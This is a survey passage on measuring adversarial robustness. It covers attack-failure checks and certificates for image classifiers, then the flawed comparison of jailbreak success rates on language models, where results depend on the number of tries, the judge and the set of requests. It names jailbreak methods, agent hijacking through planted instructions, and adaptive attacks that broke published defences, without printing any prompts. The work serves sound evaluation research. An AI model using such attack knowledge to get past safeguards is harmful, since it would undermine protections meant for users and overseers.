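Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the designers' result, which had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. In nine tests of randomised defences, a version of AutoAttack that averaged over the randomness always gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven tests. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't consider it conclusive.

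### Where AutoAttack is not enough

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use AutoAttack for their RobustBench leaderboard but exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation loop before answering. They argue that such defences usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them.

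AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets these rules. The k-winners-take-all network in the table has a gradient and no randomness, yet Croce and colleagues report that its robust accuracy later fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had done better than the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, which was a warning sign. RobustBench now flags results with this pattern and invites adaptive attacks on those models.

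AutoAttack is a poor way to make adversarial examples on one model for use on another. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a defence that adds a differential-equation layer to an adversarially trained network. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, both directly and with examples transferred from the network without the layer, and reported an improvement from 53.69% to 57.76%. But when AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. The network without the layer was already fairly robust, so most of the images in the transfer test were unaltered.

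On 1,000 images, the defence had 60.9% accuracy against AutoAttack's transferred output and 52.2% against that of APGD, which kept raising the loss on every image. The original network had 53.9% accuracy, so the extra layer apparently made it slightly weaker.

This was one of nine defences in the study that adjust the image or the model for each input. Their designers had overestimated the robust accuracy of all nine, and four of the defences weakened a network that was already robust. Another defence took 518 times as long as the plain network to classify an image, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

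### Checks whose answer is known in advance

Some tests have a result that the tester can predict whether the model is robust or not. If the prediction fails, the attack is at fault. Carlini and colleagues recommend these:

| Check | What should happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | The attack succeeds on every image | Some images survive at any budget |
| Raise the budget gradually | The success rate never falls | A larger budget gives fewer successes |
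| Double the number of steps | The success rate hardly changes | Robust accuracy drops noticeably |
| Compare PGD with FGSM | Many steps do better than one | The single step does better |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It finds almost nothing new | It breaks images that the gradient attack missed |
| Add random noise of the same size | Noise succeeds less often than the attack | Noise breaks images that the attack missed |
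| Fix a defence's random numbers | The attack succeeds more easily | The defence still looks strong |

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so any failure must come from the search. Even an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. No model can do better than guessing at that budget, so a robust accuracy curve that levels off above chance is evidence of a broken attack. This check would catch the failure on the rounded four-pixel image, which FGSM leaves unchanged at every budget.

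A gradient attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 usually levels off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. Levelling off alone doesn't show that the defence is strong. Croce and Hein found that for almost any fixed step size, PGD's loss stopped rising after a few steps, at a lower value than APGD reached. The tester should therefore vary the step size and starting point as well as the number of steps.

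A gradient-free attack has to be compared with other attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack works. Gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image, so a short run that finds nothing is weak evidence. They also work poorly against randomised defences. Against one such defence, Croce and Hein's Square Attack left accuracy at 78.6%, while APGD with averaged gradients left it at 48.8%.

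For the noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred images. If noise makes the model misclassify an image on which the attack failed, the attack needs work. If noise finds no such image, that is little evidence of a strong defence, since adversarial examples can be extremely rare among random changes. If one random change in a billion causes an error, a million tries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

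Two further checks use models that the attack should defeat. The tester can remove the protective part of the defence, keep everything else and check whether the attack now succeeds. A tester with a new attack should also try it on a defence already known to be weak. These checks should use the same code as the real test, since Cinà and colleagues found large differences between implementations of the same attack.

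Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist to judge whether a defence is strong. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defences did not satisfy them all.

### Six signs that an attack went wrong

Robust accuracy doesn't reveal why an attack failed, but the record of the search often does. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six faults and a way to detect each one automatically:

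| Fault | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use a smooth approximation (BPDA) |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average among 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many random points |
| Faulty code | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
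| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong model attacked | The example fools a substitute but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The first two checks come before the attack and need only about ten images. After fixing any faults they reveal, the tester runs the attack on all the images and looks for faulty code, an unfinished search or the wrong model. If the attack still fails for no obvious reason, the tester runs it again on a few images with no budget limit.

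Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe a coding fault in the versions of PGD in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. These versions returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of a defence that randomly transforms images, the fault discarded successful adversarial examples for 33% of the images.

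They then repeated the original tests of seven defences, using 100 images for each, and repaired the faults that their checks detected. The table also gives the results of the two versions of APGD used in AutoAttack, here without targeting particular wrong classes:

| Defence | Faults in the original test | Original accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
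| Defensive distillation | Missing gradient, dead end | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, faulty code, unfinished search, dead end | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | Unstable loss, faulty code, unfinished search | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Unfinished search, dead end | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector using noise and nearby classes | Unfinished search, dead end | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
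| JPEG compression | Wrong model attacked | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, dead end | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The controls were an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. PGD reduced their accuracy to 0% and 48% respectively, and none of the six checks detected a fault.

The better of the two APGD attacks came close to the repaired test's result on four of the seven defences, but did much worse on random transformations, JPEG compression and k-winners-take-all. RobustBench's rules would exclude the first two but not k-winners-take-all, so a tester would need the extra checks for that defence. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still had an unfinished search and dead ends, so the 9% accuracy it measured was probably too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reached 0% on a network of this kind.

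Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six defences from leading conferences, found dead ends in all of them, and concluded that all six published evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for most of the defences. On five models, the attack got stuck on between two and five of the ten images tested, and a search that gets stuck with an unlimited budget may still work well at 8/255. One of the five also comes from a paper with models on the leaderboard, and an additional attack had lowered those models' accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The sixth result is much more suspicious because the model appeared to keep 90% accuracy, but the attack failed on all ten images even with an unlimited budget.

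Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can pass these checks and still miss the worst case. The checks detect only known faults, much as software tests detect known kinds of bug.

### What the path of an attack reveals

A PGD run also records the loss, gradient and predicted class at every step. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether these records could show how robust a model is. Durgule trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, one normally and two on adversarial examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

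Durgule recorded the average loss along the path for the two adversarially trained copies at an attack budget of 0.1. The curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, as one would expect from copies with similar robust accuracies at that budget (72.98% and 75.26%). At a budget of 0.2, the robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves can hide large differences in robustness, but the comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that a loss curve at one budget can't predict accuracy at another.

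The results for gradient direction are more useful. Durgule measured how closely the gradients at successive steps agreed in direction, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the copy trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust copy, trained at 0.2. Steady gradients make an attack easier to run, but a tester shouldn't read them as a sign of strength or weakness.

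Durgule prefers to count the steps before each image is misclassified. The normally trained network misclassified nearly all the images at the first step, while the copy trained at 0.2 still classified many correctly after all 20. This count is easy to interpret, but it depends on the step size, and an image still classified correctly after 20 steps might be misclassified at the 21st. The count is therefore more useful for checking whether the attack stopped too early than as a separate measure of robustness.

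### Planting examples during training

An average success rate doesn't identify a model's weakest points. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to create weak points that an auditor could then test. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model and use it to pick training images that seem close to a decision boundary.
2. Replace each image's correct label with the wrong class that the reference model ranks highest.
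3. Train the defended model on the changed data and keep the planted images for which it learned the wrong label.
4. Attack those images and count how often the model returns to the correct label.

In ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels changed, the model learned 67.4% of the wrong labels. An attack at 8/255 restored the correct label on 91.1% of those images, whereas a conventional attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary test images. Robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, going from 49.4% without mislabelled images to 51.3% with them.

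The figures of 91.1% and 36.8% measure different things, though Jung and Szyller take the gap between them as evidence of failures that standard tests miss. A conventional attack succeeds by changing a correct prediction to a wrong one, while an attack in the audit succeeds by undoing a mistake the auditor introduced. The altered image then gets its correct label, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The mistake may also be easy to undo because most similar training images have the correct label.

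One of their comparisons supports this explanation. For a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, they also picked images and wrong labels at random. The attack still restored 52.3% of the labels that the model had learned, compared with a conventional success rate of 38.8%. Careful selection raised this to 64.3%, so selecting weak images accounts for only part of the gap.

The audit also requires retraining the model on altered data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. It may help designers study how a training method handles isolated, mislabelled images, but its recovery rate can't replace or correct a robust accuracy measurement.

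### Certificates give the other bound

A better attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Establishing a lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no allowed perturbation of a given image changes the model's prediction. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain certificates for large networks. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

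R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst-case change a perturbation could make to the two probabilities. Moving the image by a distance r shifts each position on the normal curve by at most r/σ. At r = 0.3, the first class could fall from 0.90 to about 0.75 and the second could rise from 0.10 to about 0.25, so the answer would stay the same. At r = 0.64, both could reach 0.5, so the proof doesn't rule out an adversarial example beyond that distance, though there may not be one.

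The system has to estimate pA from a sample, which limits the radius even if every noisy copy gets the same label. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the highest lower bound it can establish for pA is about 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius rises only to about 1.91. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify.

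A radius certified in one norm also gives much weaker coverage in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.9/255. A certificate and an attack can therefore be combined only if both use the same model, images, norm and budget.

Certified models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. When Jung and Szyller trained the same kind of network in several ways on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 84.2% with ordinary adversarial training, 74.4% with randomised smoothing, and only 35.9% with a method that certifies robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. RobustBench reports only upper bounds on robustness because certificates often greatly underestimate it, especially for models not trained for certification.

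Jung and Szyller also used their planted images to test the certificates. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for planted images and 0.449 for ordinary ones. No attack restored a correct label within a positive certified radius. The certified radii were therefore correctly smaller for the images that were easier to change.

### Reporting both bounds

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. After the strongest available attack, the model still classifies 620 correctly. A verifier proves that 480 of those will remain correct under any perturbation within the same budget. The results divide the images into three groups:

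| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Proved correct throughout the budget | 480 |
| Neither broken nor proved | 140 |
| Misclassified before or during the attack | 380 |

The robust accuracy on these images lies between 48% and 62%. Better attacks may break some of the 140 undecided images, and better proofs may show that others are robust. If an attack breaks one of the 480 proved images, either the attack went outside the budget or the certificate is wrong. A probabilistic certificate can occasionally be wrong by chance, and earlier work cited by Jung and Szyller found that rounding errors could also invalidate certificates.

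The two bounds describe only the images tested. A different random sample of 1,000 would usually move each bound by up to about three percentage points. Carlini and colleagues note that proofs, too, cover only particular images and guarantee nothing about the next image a user submits.

Two-sided bounds also limit how confidently a tester can rank models. If a second model's robust accuracy on the same images lies between 50% and 58%, either model could be more robust. If the attack had instead cut the second model's accuracy to 45%, the first would be more robust on those images regardless of later attacks, because its robust accuracy is proved to be at least 48%.

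## Comparing success rates on language models

In a test on images, the tester can check exactly whether the perturbation stayed within its budget and whether the classifier's answer matches the correct label. The tester can make neither check on a language model. The usual test is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. No agreed budget limits how much the attacker may change the request, and a judge, who may be a person but is more often another model, has to read each reply and decide whether the attack succeeded. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

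Papers rank models and attacks by a single attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when such a comparison is meaningful and conclude that many published ones do not support the claims made from them. They also object to the name, because the rate is normally the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Papers also differ on how many tries the attacker gets for each request.

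### The rate observed and the quantity behind it

Chouldechova and colleagues compare a jailbreak test to a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, doctors care about the result because of what it implies for other patients. Each percentage estimates a survival rate in the wider population, and that rate is called the estimand.

A jailbreak's measured success rate is an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds on a request of the relevant kind. To define that probability, the tester has to specify what counts as a harmful reply, which population of requests matters, and what conditions the attacker works under. The test then relies on a judge, which may misapply the definition of harm, and a list of requests, which may not represent the population well.

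They give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Three-year survival under one treatment and two-year survival under another are not, however many patients take part.
- **Measurement validity:** each observed rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to measure.

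A larger test reduces sampling error, but it can't fix a failure of either condition.

### One try against 392

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The paper introducing the Generation Exploitation method reported a success rate of 0.89 for that method and 0.31 for GCG, an established attack. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, while GCG drew one. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge to assess.

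If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will almost always count as a success under the 392-try rule and almost never under the other. The real procedure uses a scoring model, which Chouldechova and colleagues found lowered the rate only modestly. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the candidate inputs it generates during its 500-step search. Without such a test, the two figures don't show which method is better.

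They also repeated part of the original study on two Llama 2 models, generating 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

The two results are compatible because an average over requests hides how the chances are spread. Take ten requests:

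| Chance of success on each try | Average success, one try | Average success, 49 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for two requests, 0% for eight | 20% | 20% |
| 20% for all ten | 20% | Almost 100% |

Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from almost zero to a small one. Over 49 tries, a small chance on each try becomes a larger chance of succeeding at least once.

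Testers can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the average rate for one attempt. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks by planting instructions in data it would read. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% rate suggests that success was very unlikely in some cases, which only repeated testing of each case can reveal.

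### Plain repetition as a baseline

Repeating a request unchanged can raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a benchmark that had compared 17 jailbreak methods and allowed most of them about 50 tries. The benchmark's baseline, one reply to each unaltered request, had a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 replies to each unaltered request at a high temperature, the rate was 0.83. The best published method had reached 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and many of the others were below 0.6.

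The judges were not identical, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 does not reliably measure what the best method adds. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies, but even a small difference could account for the five-point gap. The result still shows that one unaltered try is the wrong baseline for a method that gets 50 tries. A new method should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

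Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 replies per request, the judges gave success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, while the researchers' informal reading of the replies gave about 42%. Repetition had clearly worked on some requests, but the measured size of the effect depended on the judge.

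The number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed an attack called DeepInception one reply per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When each attack was allowed at most five replies, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the change in the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

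Most attacks have other settings too, and papers tend to report the result from the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of the PAIR attack on one model. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average success rate was 39.7%. For 88% of requests, at least one of the nine versions succeeded. They want papers to report all three figures.

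Six of the nine versions had only one or two rounds in which to refine the input, while the best had three. The three versions with three rounds averaged 59%, so much of the gap between the best version and the overall average came from giving some versions fewer rounds. The combined figure of 88% also reflects more tries than the best version's 69%. Running the best version several times might have closed some of that gap, so a fair test of whether the versions complement each other would compare their combined success rate with that of repeated runs of the best one.

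The right number of tries depends on the threat model. One try is a sensible limit if the system bans an attacker after the first offence, but not if the attacker can retry without penalty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of tries. Like the security evaluation curve for images, this plot lets readers look up the success rate for the number of tries their own attacker would have.

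### What the judge counts as success

Nguyen and colleagues also scored eight attacks on three models with three judges. The simplest judge counts any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Another is a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The last is Qwen3, a language model, which follows written instructions to score how specific and convincing a reply is and gives refusals zero. The table shows average success rates for four of the attacks and for all eight:

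| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks with two of the judges and last with Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker nothing useful.

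The classifier gives translation a much higher success rate than Qwen3 does and DeepInception a much lower one, so the judges differ in more than strictness. Qwen3's rates aren't necessarily right, because nobody had checked its accuracy in this setting and the persuasion attack, which it ranks first, used Qwen3 to write its inputs.

A different judge can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

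### How judge error biases a comparison

Suppose that the true success rate is α. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per request, the expected success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Attacks succeed on each half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The expected success rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. The true and false positive rates in this table follow from those figures:

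| System | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |

If a judge makes more false alarms on system A and misses more successes on system B, using it for both systems doesn't make the comparison fair, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each. One group of researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, a mistake that was rare with other models.

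False alarms matter more as the number of tries grows. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If these errors are independent and the judge checks every reply, about 98% of requests will have at least one flagged reply after 392 tries. An attack with a real 1% chance of success per try would give the same result.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human raters on this kind of data, using five kinds of attack on four open models. Human raters agreed with one judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies it had flagged as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Their accuracy also depended on the model under attack. For plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1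 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

Comparing judges in general to a coin toss is too harsh, because the sample left out every reply that the flagging judge had considered safe, including the plain refusals that are presumably easiest to classify. But a success rate counts flagged replies, so the 22% figure is still alarming for anyone who relied on that judge, though it would vary with the mix of attacks.

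In one of the study's comparisons, the Best-of-N attack, which can try up to 10,000 variations per request, had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. The correction multiplies the rate by the share of replies flagged by the judge that people also consider harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back successes the judge missed. The study also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request, because a single one can be weak evidence of a real success.

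### Correcting a judged rate

A fuller correction solves the judge-error formula for α. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this for any task with a yes-or-no judgement. In the notation used here, it is

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the false difference disappears.

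The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the test of system A used 100 requests, and people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies to measure the judge. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.68 for the true success rate. The interval for the uncorrected rate of 0.60 would be narrower, at about 0.50 to 0.70, but centred on the wrong value.

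*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one system on another, to save on labelling, can be worse than no correction. If the tester applies system A's error rates to system B, the corrected rate for B is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27. The false gap between the two systems grows from 0.14 to 0.23, because the correction divides any mismatch by TPR − FPR. In a case study with biology exam questions, Fiedler found that shared error rates made the better of two models look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The tester therefore needs human labels for each system, and for each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of reply. When the attacker gets many tries, the tester has to use the labels to measure the errors of the whole procedure, including how it picks a reply.

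Correcting for the judge does not help if the requests themselves are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activity in the 160-request benchmark, which were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy. They found one request where complying would clearly break the policy, seven that were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it, and two that were clearly acceptable. The benchmark had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as evidence of a weakness. The same problem affects the 0.83 for plain repetition. That figure can still serve as a baseline for methods tested on the same requests, but it does not measure the chance of getting harmful help from the model.

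### Are language models harder to evaluate?

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. Limiting the perturbation made sense for images because the limit was meant to keep the correct label the same. A harmful reply is harmful whatever the input was, so there is no similar reason to limit the input. Some inputs should presumably still not count, such as one that supplies the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, but no standard rule excludes them.

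Judges also make it easy to overrate a defence. A designer could block every reply the judge flags, and the defence would then get a perfect score even if it let through all the harmful replies the judge misses. A model that refuses everything would also score perfectly, so the tester has to measure usefulness too, and there is no single test of usefulness for a general-purpose model. Even people can struggle to judge harm, because someone without the relevant expertise can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a result impossible to reproduce.

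A failed attack is also weaker evidence that a defence is strong. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts along a gradient. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated searches did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve defences. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now design attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 published ones, so any rating of a defence's strength needs a date.

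Rando and colleagues acknowledge several opposing views, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. This may be true, but it doesn't make the measurements any more reliable. Another view is that preventing jailbreaks is conceptually simpler, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier has to give the right answer for every image. This goal does avoid the difficulty of deciding when a changed image has a new correct label, but someone still has to decide which replies are harmful.

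For scientific work, Rando and colleagues want researchers to study narrow, formal problems, like the small perturbations studied in image models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case and calls for shared leaderboards and more work on open models. Neither proposal would stop researchers from demonstrating real weaknesses. One harmful reply proves that a model can produce it, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such demonstrations from their criticism because the demonstrations don't depend on a success rate.

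Another opposing view is that a complex system of defences may be secure enough if it makes success unlikely enough. Whether it does depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with five tries at a given request succeeds about 5% of the time, while an attacker with 392 tries succeeds about 98% of the time. To support a claim that the system is secure enough, the designer would have to measure the chance of success for each kind of request, using a judge with known error rates, and show that an attacker can't get more tries by opening another account.

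## What a sound definition of strength would need to include

An attack's success rate on a language model depends on the judge, the requests and the number of tries. Measures of strength for image classifiers depend on similar choices, and nobody can check a claim that leaves them out. A sound definition has to specify what is being rated, the threat model, the target, what counts as a valid success, the amount of computation used, how results are combined, the uncertainty and the date.

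### The thing rated

A sound definition of strength needs to name what is being rated, because papers use the word for different things. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses "attack strength" for the budget ε and, on the same page, "perturbation strength" for the attack's success rate. Usage was still inconsistent in 2026, when *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* labelled a column of budgets "attack strength" and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* called FGSM "a lower bound on attack strength", meaning how well the method searches. At 8/255, FGSM and PGD are equally strong if strength means the budget, but FGSM is usually much weaker if it means the quality of the search.

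### The threat model and the target

The threat model has to specify who moves first, as well as the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the designer has a large advantage if the attacker must choose a method before the defence exists. The designer can then collect examples made by that method and train a detector on them. If the detector comes first, the attacker can adapt to it. A detector that catches 98% of examples from an unaware attacker may therefore be strong when the attacker moves first and nearly useless when the designer does. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that stating the order of moves might have prevented some of the repeated cycles in which detectors were proposed and then broken.

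An attack's strength must also be defined relative to the models it is run on, since training a model on adversarial examples can reverse a ranking of attacks. A tester who makes a claim about a whole class of models has to say how the tested ones were chosen. For defences, Carlini and colleagues add that it is not meaningful to compare one built for ℓ∞ changes with one built for ℓ0 changes.

### What counts as a valid success

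Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of success in the literature. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer for an input x, and c(x) the correct answer. The altered input x′ counts as a success under these conditions:

| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

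Each condition gives two measures of a classifier:

Risk at budget r = P[some x′ within distance r of x is a success]

Robustness = E[distance from x to the nearest success]

The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original input and small changes never alter the correct answer. Otherwise they can give very different values. Diochnos and colleagues show this with strings of bits, where the correct answer is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 10 bits to be 1, but the classifier requires those 10 and 90 irrelevant ones. In a random string, about 50 of these 100 bits are 0, so an attacker has to flip about 50 bits to change the classifier's answer to "yes". Flipping only the zeros among the 10 relevant bits, about 5 on average, changes the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". The classifier's robustness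 is therefore about 50 under the first two definitions and about 5 under the error-region definition.

Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST digits into other digits. A certified model that kept its original answer failed under the error-region definition but not under the other two.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still lists all three definitions, which give different results for a perfect classifier. Such a classifier makes no errors, so its error-region robustness is infinite, but it can look fragile under the other two definitions because its prediction changes when the correct label changes.

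For security, a successful attack should require both a wrong answer from the classifier and an altered input that still serves the attacker's purpose. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it guarantees the wrong answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the input is still useful to the attacker. If someone alters a malicious program so much that it becomes harmless, and the detector still flags it, the detector has made an error but the attacker has gained nothing. For photographs, the second requirement usually means that the correct label has not changed.

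A tester rarely knows the correct label of an altered image and has to use the original label instead, so people should check a sample of the successes. A precise rule for success is not enough if it has little to do with harm. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a language model's reply as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

### Cost, combined results, uncertainty and date

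All three definitions depend only on whether a successful input exists, not on how hard it is to find. This is a cautious way to judge a defence, but it gives the same result whether an attack takes a second or a year.

The US standards agency, NIST, defines the security strength of a cryptographic algorithm as the amount of work needed to break it. A strength of S bits means roughly 2^S basic operations, and one NIST recommendation allows values of 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits. By comparison, an attack on an image classifier that makes 1,000 passes through a network, each taking ten billion operations, uses 10¹³ operations in total, or about 2⁴³. A single figure like this wouldn't describe a defended classifier well, because the attack may succeed on some images at the first step while others have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. A curve of attack success against computation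 gives more information.

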